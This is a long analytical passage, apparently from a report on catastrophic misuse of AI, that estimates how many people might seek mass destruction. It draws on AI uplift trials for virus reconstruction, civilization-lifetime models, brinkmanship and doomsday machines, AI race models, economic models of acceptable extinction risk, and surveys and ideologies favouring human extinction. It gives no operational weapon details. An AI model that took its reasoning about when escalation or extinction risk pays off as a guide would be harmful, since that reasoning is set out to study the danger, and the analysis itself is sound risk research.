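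The newest trial does little to settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how much the company's Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Beam helped less, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial involved no laboratory work, and comparing two AI models cannot show how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but there seem to be no published laboratory results for novices using models from 2026.

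Forecasters expect better laboratory help to raise the risk of an outbreak, but less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The risk would double if, for example, novices account for about a quarter of it today and the risk from them rises fivefold while everything else stays the same. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a supplied laboratory would carry over to a real attack.

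### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar arithmetic to whole civilizations. He wanted to know whether their destruction by technology might explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. In his model, E people or groups could each end their civilization, and each does so with probability P in any year. They act independently, and every attempt succeeds. A civilization ends when it can no longer communicate with other stars, though Sotos says the mathematics would work equally well for extinction. Under these assumptions, a civilization has a 50 per cent chance of ending within about 0.7/(E × P) years.

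Sotos puts E at about 2 for Earth when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's yearly probability of ending it would have to be below 0.035 per cent. He expects biotechnology to raise E enormously. To estimate the increase, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found that nearly 180,000 people had written five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. By his formula, if each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be about 39 years. At 1 in 100 million, it would be about 390 years. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years drops to about 190.

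The figure of 180,000 is a rough guide to how many people could use a technique that does not exist yet, and Sotos accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. More importantly, his E includes only people who can make a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, so the difficulty of doing this affects only the size of E, and s in the earlier formula is 1. With a million such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the median survival time falls to about eight months.

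An earlier model, which Sotos cites from Cooper (2013), gives a very different result. It assumes 10 billion people, each with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, which implies roughly a thousand attacks in the first year. Yet the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, probably because attacks also kill potential attackers. Once only 300,000 people are left, an attack comes about every 33 years, and the population, which grows 2 per cent a year in the model, nearly doubles in between. The model is crude, since it assumes that so few people could still make such weapons, but it shows how a motive that easily wrecks civilization might take a very long time to cause extinction.

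### Where the numbers could mislead

The alarming results depend mostly on the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A million people with a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year would make about 50 attempts in 50 years. If each attempt has its own 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39 per cent. But suppose every attacker uses the same method, perhaps because they all follow the same AI's advice, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the method works at all. Then either nearly all the attempts succeed or none do, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent and would barely rise with more attackers.

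The risk can also increase when one person's decision influences others. Bostrom expects that once one person had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to many others, so p would rise.

Defences also improve, which would shorten T. If a vaccine or a detection system closed off a method of attack after five years instead of 50, the 39 per cent would drop to about 5 per cent. Sotos doubts that this would protect a civilization for long, because there may be very many possible attacks and each would need its own defence. Governments would also have to detect an attack, make the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the agent spread. His argument is stronger for biology than for technologies in general, since the vulnerable periods Bostrom describes can end.

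Attackers who need months of coaching from a company's model leave that company a long record of what they are doing, and the least skilled attackers, who are the ones AI adds to N, need the most coaching. If this allowed the authorities to stop nine in ten attempts, the 39 per cent would again fall to about 5 per cent. Interception would work even against people whom no threat of punishment deters. This protection disappears if attackers can run a capable model on their own computers. Amodei also worries that companies might drop the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because in some models the classifiers make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users.

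For extinction, the largest uncertainty is s. Whether any attack could kill everyone is a scientific question, and counting the people willing to try can't answer it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls simple, easily executed methods of enormous destruction "recipes for ruin", and uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in an inert oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

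Nielsen argues that people on Earth might be equally ignorant of some recipe, but there may be no such recipe. If a million people had the means, each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year, and each attempt had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, there would be about 500 attempts over 50 years and the chance of extinction would be about 0.005 per cent. Some of those attempts could still kill millions.

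## Why a self-interested actor may accept a risk to everyone

Krueger remarks that selfish people will accept some risk of destroying the world for a large personal benefit. How much risk they would accept depends largely on what happens to them if they refuse. A president with a comfortable retirement ahead has little reason to risk a nuclear war over a border dispute. A ruler whose generals will shoot him if he loses the disputed territory may accept that risk, even though he wants to live as much as the president does.

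### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists say a ruler is gambling for resurrection when he takes a large risk because he is about to lose everything anyway. Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, where the gambler is a head of state who knows much more about a foreign intervention than the voters do. The gamble makes sense for a leader who already expects to lose office, because a victory abroad might save his position, while a defeat would only remove him from an office he was going to lose anyway. He may therefore want a war that his country would be better off avoiding.

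How much a leader would risk to stay in power depends on what happens to people who lose it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) covers 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003 and records what happened to them in the year after they left. Of those who left by the normal rules, for example by retiring or losing an election, 92 per cent went unpunished, compared with only 20 per cent of those removed by means such as coups, revolts and invasions. Of the second group, about 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent were imprisoned and 18 per cent were killed.

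A leader who fears a coup can gain by starting an international crisis. Goemans estimates that a leader who took power irregularly, in a country that is changing its political system, has a 27 per cent chance of losing office by force within three years if he stays at peace. Starting a crisis and winning it cuts this to about 12 per cent, and a draw cuts it to 14 per cent. Losing raises the risk by only about 3 percentage points compared with staying at peace.

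Losing a full war is much worse for the leader. In a regime that mixes democracy and autocracy, a leader who took power irregularly has a 33 per cent chance of losing it by force within five years if he stays at peace, and a 62 per cent chance if he starts a war and loses. Goemans thinks this refutes the mechanism in Downs and Rocke, because defeat does leave leaders worse off. But a leader who is already nearly certain of a violent end has little more to lose, and Goemans accepts that for leaders who fear such an end "a gamble for survival might be worth it". In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) used the same fear to explain why German and Russian leaders fought on in the First World War after realising they were losing.

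Personal responsibility seems to strengthen the effect. In a dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders who were responsible for a war were more likely to be punished if it went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. These leaders were risking the lives of their own people and their enemies, though, and very few of them could have endangered everyone.

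### When everyone's death counts no more than one's own

Suppose a ruler must either concede to his enemies or escalate. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. If he concedes, he has a 0.1 chance of keeping both his power and his life, and otherwise his enemies kill him. If he escalates, he has a 0.3 chance of winning, a 0.5 chance of losing and dying, and a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, including him.

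Suppose the actor values ruling at 1 and dying at 0, whether he dies alone or with everyone else. Conceding is then worth 0.1 to him and escalating is worth 0.3. He escalates because he wants to live, and escalating triples his chance of survival.

Now let L be how much worse he would find the catastrophe than his own death alone. Escalating is then worth 0.3 − 0.2L, which is less than 0.1 only if L is greater than 1. So he is deterred only if the deaths of others matter more to him than the difference between ruling and dying.

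More generally, L has to exceed his chance of winning minus his chance of surviving a concession, divided by the chance of catastrophe. If an AI that planned his campaign raised his chance of winning to 0.6, L would have to be above 2.5. A lower chance of catastrophe also makes him harder to deter:

| Chance that escalation causes a catastrophe | How large L must be to stop him |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Above 1 |
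| 0.02 | Above 10 |
| 0.002 | Above 100 |

Even slight concern for strangers can deter a self-interested actor when the risk is high. If he counted each of 8 billion other deaths as a billionth of the gap between dying and ruling, their combined weight, L, would be 8 times that gap. This would stop him from taking a 0.2 chance of catastrophe but not a 0.02 chance. If 50 such actors each took an independent 0.02 chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 64 per cent.

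A safe way out could persuade a ruler to concede even if he has no concern for others. If he can go into comfortable exile after losing power instead of dying, conceding is the better choice for him as long as exile is worth more than about 22 per cent of what ruling is worth. Offers of exile don't always work. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in Libya in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary.

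### Brinkmanship

The ruler in the example regards the catastrophe as an unwanted side effect. A leader can also use the danger itself to get his way, as the economist Thomas Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Saying that one *might* start a war is no better, since the opponent can guess that the threatener will decide against it when the time comes. Schelling's solution is a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener creates a situation in which a false alarm, a misunderstanding or somebody's panic could start a war, even if neither government chooses it. His example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the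 boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes believable.

Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where people can slip despite their best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to them. The slope is also uneven, so nobody knows exactly how dangerous the next step is. He considers a cliff edge a misleading image because a person can stand there safely and decide whether to jump.

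Small risks suit this tactic better than large ones. Someone who threatens certain war and is ignored has to start the war or back down in public. If he threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, he can carry out the threat and still have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding war. Schelling also considers a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent risk of disaster every week until one of them complies. The total risk is nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year.

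The contest favours whoever will accept more risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 1 and dying in the disaster is worth 0. A president for whom backing down is worth 0.8 would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of disaster to win. For the cornered ruler, backing down is worth 0.1, so he would accept up to 90 per cent. If both knew these limits, the president ought to give way early, but if neither is sure how far the other will go, both may let the risk grow for some time.

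AI could supply the element of chance in a deterrent threat. A government might hand decisions about retaliation to an AI system so that its enemy would believe nobody could call the retaliation off. If the system followed its instructions and retaliated after a false alarm, it could start a war even if everyone involved wanted to survive. That war would count as misuse, because the harm would come from the government's recklessness.

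### A weapon that would kill everyone, built by someone who wants to live

Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists ways to make a costly threat believable. A threatener can put up something valuable as a forfeit, seem irrational, keep the victim unsure of what would be rational, or bind himself irrevocably. Schelling imagines a threatener binding himself with a little black box that has a roulette wheel inside. Each day the box has a known chance of setting off total war, and its owner can't switch it off until the enemy gives in.

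Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of irrevocable commitment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine is a device that could destroy all human life, connected to sensors and a computer. It would go off automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line, such as exploding several nuclear weapons over the owner's country. An enemy who knew about the machine could not hope that the victim would decide against retaliating after the attack, because the victim would no longer have a choice.

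A selfish ruler might find this attractive. Suppose that without the machine there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills him (these numbers are also invented). With it, the chance of an attack falls to 0.1 per cent, but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the machine goes off by mistake. His own yearly risk of death drops from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If he cares only about himself, he should build it, even though the yearly risk of extinction rises from zero to 0.6 per cent.

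Kahn did not recommend building a doomsday machine. He thought it would be a very effective deterrent, but that a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. Enemy leaders would be just as frightened of a weapon that was certain to kill only them and their country, so self-interest favours a doomsday machine only where killing everyone is easier than reliably killing the attacker. This might be true for a small state that can't get missiles past its enemy's defences, or for any weapon that spreads by itself. An AI that helped such a state build the weapon would be helping a government that hoped never to use it.

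### Racing to build AI

Competition can lead people to accept a shared risk even when no one makes threats. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

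A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, much as the cornered ruler's own death was as bad for him as everyone's death.

Suppose none of n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and at that level no team gains from changing its precautions. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

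Setting μ to 1 gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams would do better by cooperating. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety. Committing alone is risky for either team, because the other would then be more likely to win.

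In many cases, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ set to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does one that sees a rival close behind. The model leaves out teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

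In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply ideas from nuclear strategy to this race. They argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI, perhaps by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction and hope it would discourage anyone from racing for dominance. But a state deciding whether to strike faces a choice like the cornered ruler's, between accepting defeat and risking the kind of war that Rendall and colleagues warned of in 2026. The threat also works less well if rivals can hide their progress.

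### How much extinction risk growth might be worth

The benefits of AI might tempt even people without a rival to take the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance (a figure Jones says he made up) of killing everyone.

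He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer this ratio rises, because another year of life becomes more valuable and another purchase less so. In the model it is best to keep using AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

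| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a risk aversion of 1, the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise the ratio from 6 to 10. At 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, so people soon have more to lose than to gain. Even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, or 2.6 per cent at 3.

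If AI raised growth to 10 per cent and also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable one-off risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent at a risk aversion of 3. Jones infers that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. A billionaire or dictator might therefore refuse to risk extinction for more money but accept a considerable risk for another century of life.

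The planner in Jones's model wants the best for everyone, which makes the 33 per cent more surprising. But the planner behaves rather like a selfish person, because in the model a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lead to more caution.

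A selfish actor has no reason to count future generations, while a planner who gives them more weight can be far more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run extinction risk seems almost negligible, especially if the planner discounts the future only slightly and AI would bring fast growth. Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives the future full weight, provided that AI doesn't lengthen lives.

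In both Armstrong's model and Jones's, the disaster comes from unsafe AI, which counts as misalignment rather than misuse. The models still show how weakly self-interest can protect people from a shared danger. Armstrong's reasoning would also apply to misuse if two governments raced to have AI design weapons and neglected containment to save time.

### What might hold such an actor back

Few real leaders care as little about other people as the ruler in the example. Most have families, and many care about their nation and how history will remember them. A general catastrophe would destroy their families and nation and leave nobody to remember them, so L could easily be greater than 1.

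The same attachments can also make a leader more willing to escalate. Suppose a ruler believes that defeat would destroy his family and nation as well as himself, and that losing them would be as bad for him as dying instead of ruling. Conceding then becomes much worse, because it nearly always ends in defeat. L would have to be above 3 to stop him, instead of above 1. A leader who loves his country and thinks it is about to perish may be more dangerous than one who cares only about himself.

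Institutions probably do more to restrain leaders. Goemans estimates that the leader of a parliamentary democracy who took office normally and stays at peace has about a 5 per cent chance of losing power by force within five years, compared with 23 per cent for a similar leader of a mixed regime. Leaders who can expect to retire safely have little reason to gamble for survival. Most leaders, unlike the president with the obedient AI, also depend on ministers and officers who may refuse a dangerous order. Neither restraint applies to a gang or a lone individual. Schelling adds that shared decision-making also introduces chance, since a crisis decision can depend on who happens to be in the room.

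The calculations also assume that people know the odds. If the ruler thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.02 when it is really 0.2, L has to exceed 10, rather than 1, to stop him. Others will overestimate the danger and concede when they could have escalated. But these mistakes don't cancel out, because people who underestimate the danger are more likely to go ahead.

Experience may not correct them either. Schelling points out that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to conclude that it is safe, and the same is true of a government that has come through a crisis. If each escalation carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a leader has about an even chance of getting through three of them, and may then believe that escalating is safer than it is.

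## What surveys show about how many people want destruction

The leaders in those calculations endanger everyone but want to live themselves. Other people say they would like to see society destroyed, and surveys can give a rough estimate of how many. That estimate matters because Bostrom's figure of one in a million was a guess.

David Althaus, a researcher who has written about malevolent people in power, has said he knew of no estimate of how many people want to kill everyone. He was more interested in people who would make the long-term future worse if they gained influence, since there are plausibly many more of them. Researchers have instead measured related attitudes, such as a wish to tear society down, a liking for cruelty and the opinion that human extinction would be good.

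### The Need for Chaos

Political psychologists call a wish to destroy the existing order and start again "Need for Chaos". They measure it by asking how far people agree with seven statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some are political, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Others describe enjoying destruction, for example by getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. The most extreme describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start over.

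In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021) put these statements to 12,250 people, about 5,000 each in the United States and the United Kingdom and roughly 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. They then used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and settled on four groups.

| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Average score: disaster fantasy | Average score: "destroying beautiful things" |
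|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Rebuilders tend to favour tearing down political institutions but do not want destruction for its own sake. People in the High Chaos group average close to 6 on all seven statements and score highest on the one about sometimes feeling like destroying beautiful things. Men and young people were more likely than others to be in one of these two groups, and people on the far right were more likely to be in the High Chaos group. Education was less consistently related to group membership. In Australia, graduates were more likely than non-graduates to score high on all seven statements.

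The disaster fantasy comes closest to a wish for extinction, but it includes survivors, and people who enjoy it presumably expect to be among them. That fits step 2 of the self-interest argument. It isn't reassuring about harm short of extinction, though, because a disaster that killed most of humanity would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, examined why some people score high, using eight American surveys with 10,921 respondents. In a sample of about 1,000 people, the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements. Scores were higher among lonely people and among people who would take big risks to gain status. Status-seeking was not linked to higher scores among people who did not feel lonely, or among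 those who placed themselves at the top of society. People who felt that their own deserved place in society was being taken away also scored higher, but feeling this way about their group made little difference.

Petersen and his co-authors conclude that these people want disorder because they think they would rank higher afterwards, not because they hope to build a better society for everyone. Ranking higher requires other people to survive, so on this account most high scorers have more in common with the would-be ruler than with an omnicidal person. The researchers also regard the Need for Chaos as a mindset that circumstances bring out in certain personalities, rather than a fixed trait. If so, the group could grow when many people lose status.

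Plain cruelty is also common in survey answers. According to *What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on dark personality traits, over 16 per cent of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer". About 3 per cent of people who took the questionnaires on DarkFactor.org gave answers that would be concerning in someone with significant influence over transformative AI. People who seek out a test of their dark traits may not resemble the general population, and someone who wants to make some people suffer may not want everyone else to suffer.

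### Opinions about extinction and birth

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In two American samples, 6.5 and 6.8 per cent said it would be good, as did 9.1 per cent in a Chinese sample. Between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad.

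The samples were small. The 6.5 per cent is 12 people out of 185, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent. The question was also about an outcome, not about causing it. Someone might think the planet would be better off without people and still never hurt anyone.

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but few see it as uniquely bad, as many philosophers do. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Large majorities ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead. Only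 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans chose the step to extinction.

The answers changed with the description. When the researchers told British participants that survivors would go on to a very long and far better future, 77 per cent chose the step to extinction. When the victims were zebras instead of people, 44 per cent did. Schubert and his co-authors infer that people normally think much more about the immediate deaths and suffering than about the future that extinction would prevent.

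Most participants therefore treated extinction much as the planner in Jones's model does, as a very large number of deaths. This means that ordinary morality gives people a strong reason not to kill billions but only a little extra reason to spare the last survivors. Someone who had already accepted the deaths of 80 per cent of people would be held back from killing the rest mostly by self-interest or by caring about particular people.

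Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to create new people, would also lead to human extinction if everyone acted on it. Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, asked Americans recruited online how far they agreed with four antinatalist statements, and gave them questionnaires on personality and depression. People who scored higher for psychopathy agreed more with the statements (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.49 for Machiavellianism, which is a cynical readiness to use other people, and 0.54 for depression. When 99 of the participants took part again two months later, the correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism remained, at 0.50 and 0.47, but a weaker one with narcissism disappeared.

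These figures are not evidence that antinatalists are dangerous. Schönegger studied members of the public with no diagnosis, and on average they disagreed with three of the four statements. They agreed slightly with only the mildest, that people should not have a child they expect to have a miserable life. A kind person could accept that, and none of the statements was about harming anyone already alive. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* reports that early studies of antinatalism, including Schönegger's, used improvised questions whose reliability nobody had properly tested.

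### Slogans, jokes and fantasies

Support for the same statement can vary widely between surveys. An early version of the Need for Chaos research made news because 40 per cent of respondents reportedly agreed, about political and social institutions, with "just let them all burn", a figure repeated in Vice's *A shocking number of Americans want to just let them all burn*. When a national poll of 1,000 American adults used the same statement in September 2024, 21 per cent agreed, 5 per cent strongly and 16 per cent somewhat, according to MPR News' *Poll* (2024). Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but a gap this large makes agreement with the statement a poor guide to how many people have a settled wish for destruction.

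Even people who agree may not mean it literally. In the 2024 poll, 27 per cent of people who distrusted the government agreed, compared with 14 per cent of those who trusted it and 31 per cent of those who had recently been to a protest or rally. Many of them were probably expressing anger at politicians. *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) reports a survey of 1,600 Americans in which four of the statements, including the disaster fantasy, each drew agreement from fewer than 20 per cent. High scorers trusted Musk and his cuts to the federal government more than other people did. Closing government agencies is a political aim, however drastic, and it depends on society continuing.

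Other respondents are joking or not paying attention. The seven original statements all point the same way, so anyone who ticks "agree" for every one lands in the High Chaos group. If 3 people in 100 did that in Britain, they would account for the whole group there. Joking or inattention seems more likely in the Medium Chaos group, whose American and British members tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously, and Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set that group aside. Petersen and colleagues tested for automatic agreement by adding two statements worded the opposite way, and the spread of scores barely changed. Automatic agreement therefore probably doesn't explain most of the pattern, but someone who reads the statements carefully can still give consistently outrageous answers as a joke.

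Inattention can be very common in cheap online surveys. Schönegger paid 30 cents per questionnaire and excluded 82 of 276 respondents because they could not say what one of the arguments had been about. Everyone he invited back had passed that check, yet 16 of the 115 who returned failed it the second time.

Wanting destruction is also far from carrying it out. The most serious behaviour that Arceneaux and colleagues asked about was joining an illegal protest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the American High Chaos group rated their likelihood of doing this about 2.8 points higher than the Low Chaos group did, after adjustment for factors such as age and education. In Britain the gap was 0.9. Petersen and colleagues studied whether people would share hostile political rumours, which takes one click, and they acknowledge that they relied on self-reports. Neither activity requires anything like the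 persistence or willingness to die that a mass killing usually does.

Some survey errors make the desire for destruction look rarer than it is. People planning an attack have good reason to lie about it, and very isolated people may never join a survey panel. But these errors matter most for the rarest motives, which surveys could not measure well even if everyone told the truth.

### The sampling limit

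Suppose researchers ask 10,000 randomly chosen people whether they want every human being dead, everyone answers honestly, and nobody says yes. If about 3 in 10,000 people worldwide held this view, a sample of that size would still miss all of them 5 per cent of the time. The researchers could therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the share is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 2.4 million people in a world of 8 billion.

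If nobody in a sample of n people says yes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true share is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one person in a million wants everyone dead, researchers would need about three million respondents without a single yes, nearly 250 times as many as Arceneaux and colleagues surveyed. If the true share is exactly one in a million, a survey of 10,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person.

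The risk depends heavily on differences far below this limit. In the earlier calculation, a successful attack had a 39 per cent chance if one able person in a million tried each year, and was almost certain if one in 100,000 did. A survey of 10,000 people in which nobody said yes would be compatible with both rates, with a rate many times higher, and with zero.

Larger samples would still contain far more false answers than true ones, because the number of mistakes and jokes grows with the sample. If one respondent in 1,000 says, by accident or for fun, that they want destruction, a survey of three million would contain about 3,000 false yeses and perhaps three true ones. Researchers would have to interview everyone who said yes to find the three. They would then know how many people want destruction, but not how many would act on it in a given year.

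Surveys can detect only hostility that is common enough to show up in a few thousand answers. Five per cent of American adults is roughly 13 million people. If one in 1,000 of them attempted a mass killing each year, there would be 13,000 attempts, far more than actually occur. Some of the 13 million were joking or exaggerating and would be harmless whatever tools they had. Others may mean what they say but lack the patience, the skill or a weapon that could do what they imagine. Both groups give the same answers on a questionnaire, but only the second would become more dangerous if an AI supplied what they lacked.

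## What antinatalist, ecological, apocalyptic and nihilistic ideologies ask for

Some people who think humanity should end have explained their views in books, pamphlets and videos. These are far more specific than questionnaires, which record how far people agree, from 1 to 7, with sentences that researchers wrote. Readers can usually tell who the author thinks should die, whether the author expects to be alive afterwards and whether the author thinks anyone may use force. Authors differ a good deal on these points, even when they all think extinction would be good.

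These texts show that some people have argued for human extinction as an aim. They are poor evidence that anyone will act on it, because some of the most extreme are partly jokes, most readers of the serious ones never hurt anybody, and anyone planning an attack has as much reason to hide the plan in print as in a survey. The texts are more useful for learning which limits believers accept than for estimating how many people are dangerous.

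### Never being born and being better off dead

The philosopher David Benatar made the best-known case for antinatalism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). In his view, pain and pleasure are asymmetrical. If someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He points out that people feel sorry for strangers suffering in a distant country but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. Benatar concludes that creating a person always harms them, because every life has drawbacks and never existing has none.

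Benatar accepts that humanity should therefore die out, but he objects to killing people to bring this about, because it cuts short the lives of people who want to go on living. He argues that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing, because a living person has an interest in staying alive and someone who never existed has no interests. On his view, nobody has to die early, including the people who share it.

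Pro-mortalists think that existing people would be better off dead. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued in *Better No Longer to Be* (2012) that Benatar's asymmetry commits him to this view. If missing pleasures are not bad when nobody is there to miss them, then the dead lose nothing either, and they escape any future pain. Benatar replies that death differs from never having existed because it frustrates a person's plans and attachments. Even if his critics are right, a pro-mortalist would need a further premise to justify killing, such as that people may be forced into what is better for them. Few people think strangers may force a smoker to quit, even if quitting would be better for him.

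### The efilists' button

Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, spread largely through the online videos of an American, Gary Mosher. Efilists extend the antinatalist argument to every creature that can suffer, including wild animals, most of which die young from hunger, disease or predators. In their best-known thought experiment, efilists say they would press a red button that would end all life at once and without pain.

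The button removes most of the usual reasons for not killing, since nobody suffers, nobody is left to grieve and the attempt can't fail. Benatar's objection remains, because billions of people want to go on living. Someone who would press the button anyway is willing to override their wishes, which reveals something about that person's values but much less about what they would do with a real weapon.

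According to Torres, the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism, the view that the only aim of morality is to reduce suffering, seems to make a "world-exploder" the most ethical person possible. Torres adds that a negative utilitarian would favour a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone over one that would leave more people suffering. An attack that killed a million people and left the rest alive would be a moral disaster by the attacker's own standards, so the view seems to discourage lesser attacks. This limit is missing from the self-interest argument.

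This limit depends on the odds of success and the amounts of suffering involved, though. Suppose an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and would otherwise only add to the world's suffering. A negative utilitarian who thought that all future suffering was more than 999 times as bad as the suffering a failed attack would cause should, by their own reasoning, still go ahead. Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years could easily think that. The best negative utilitarian argument against the attack is that a failure would make governments more watchful and a later attempt harder.

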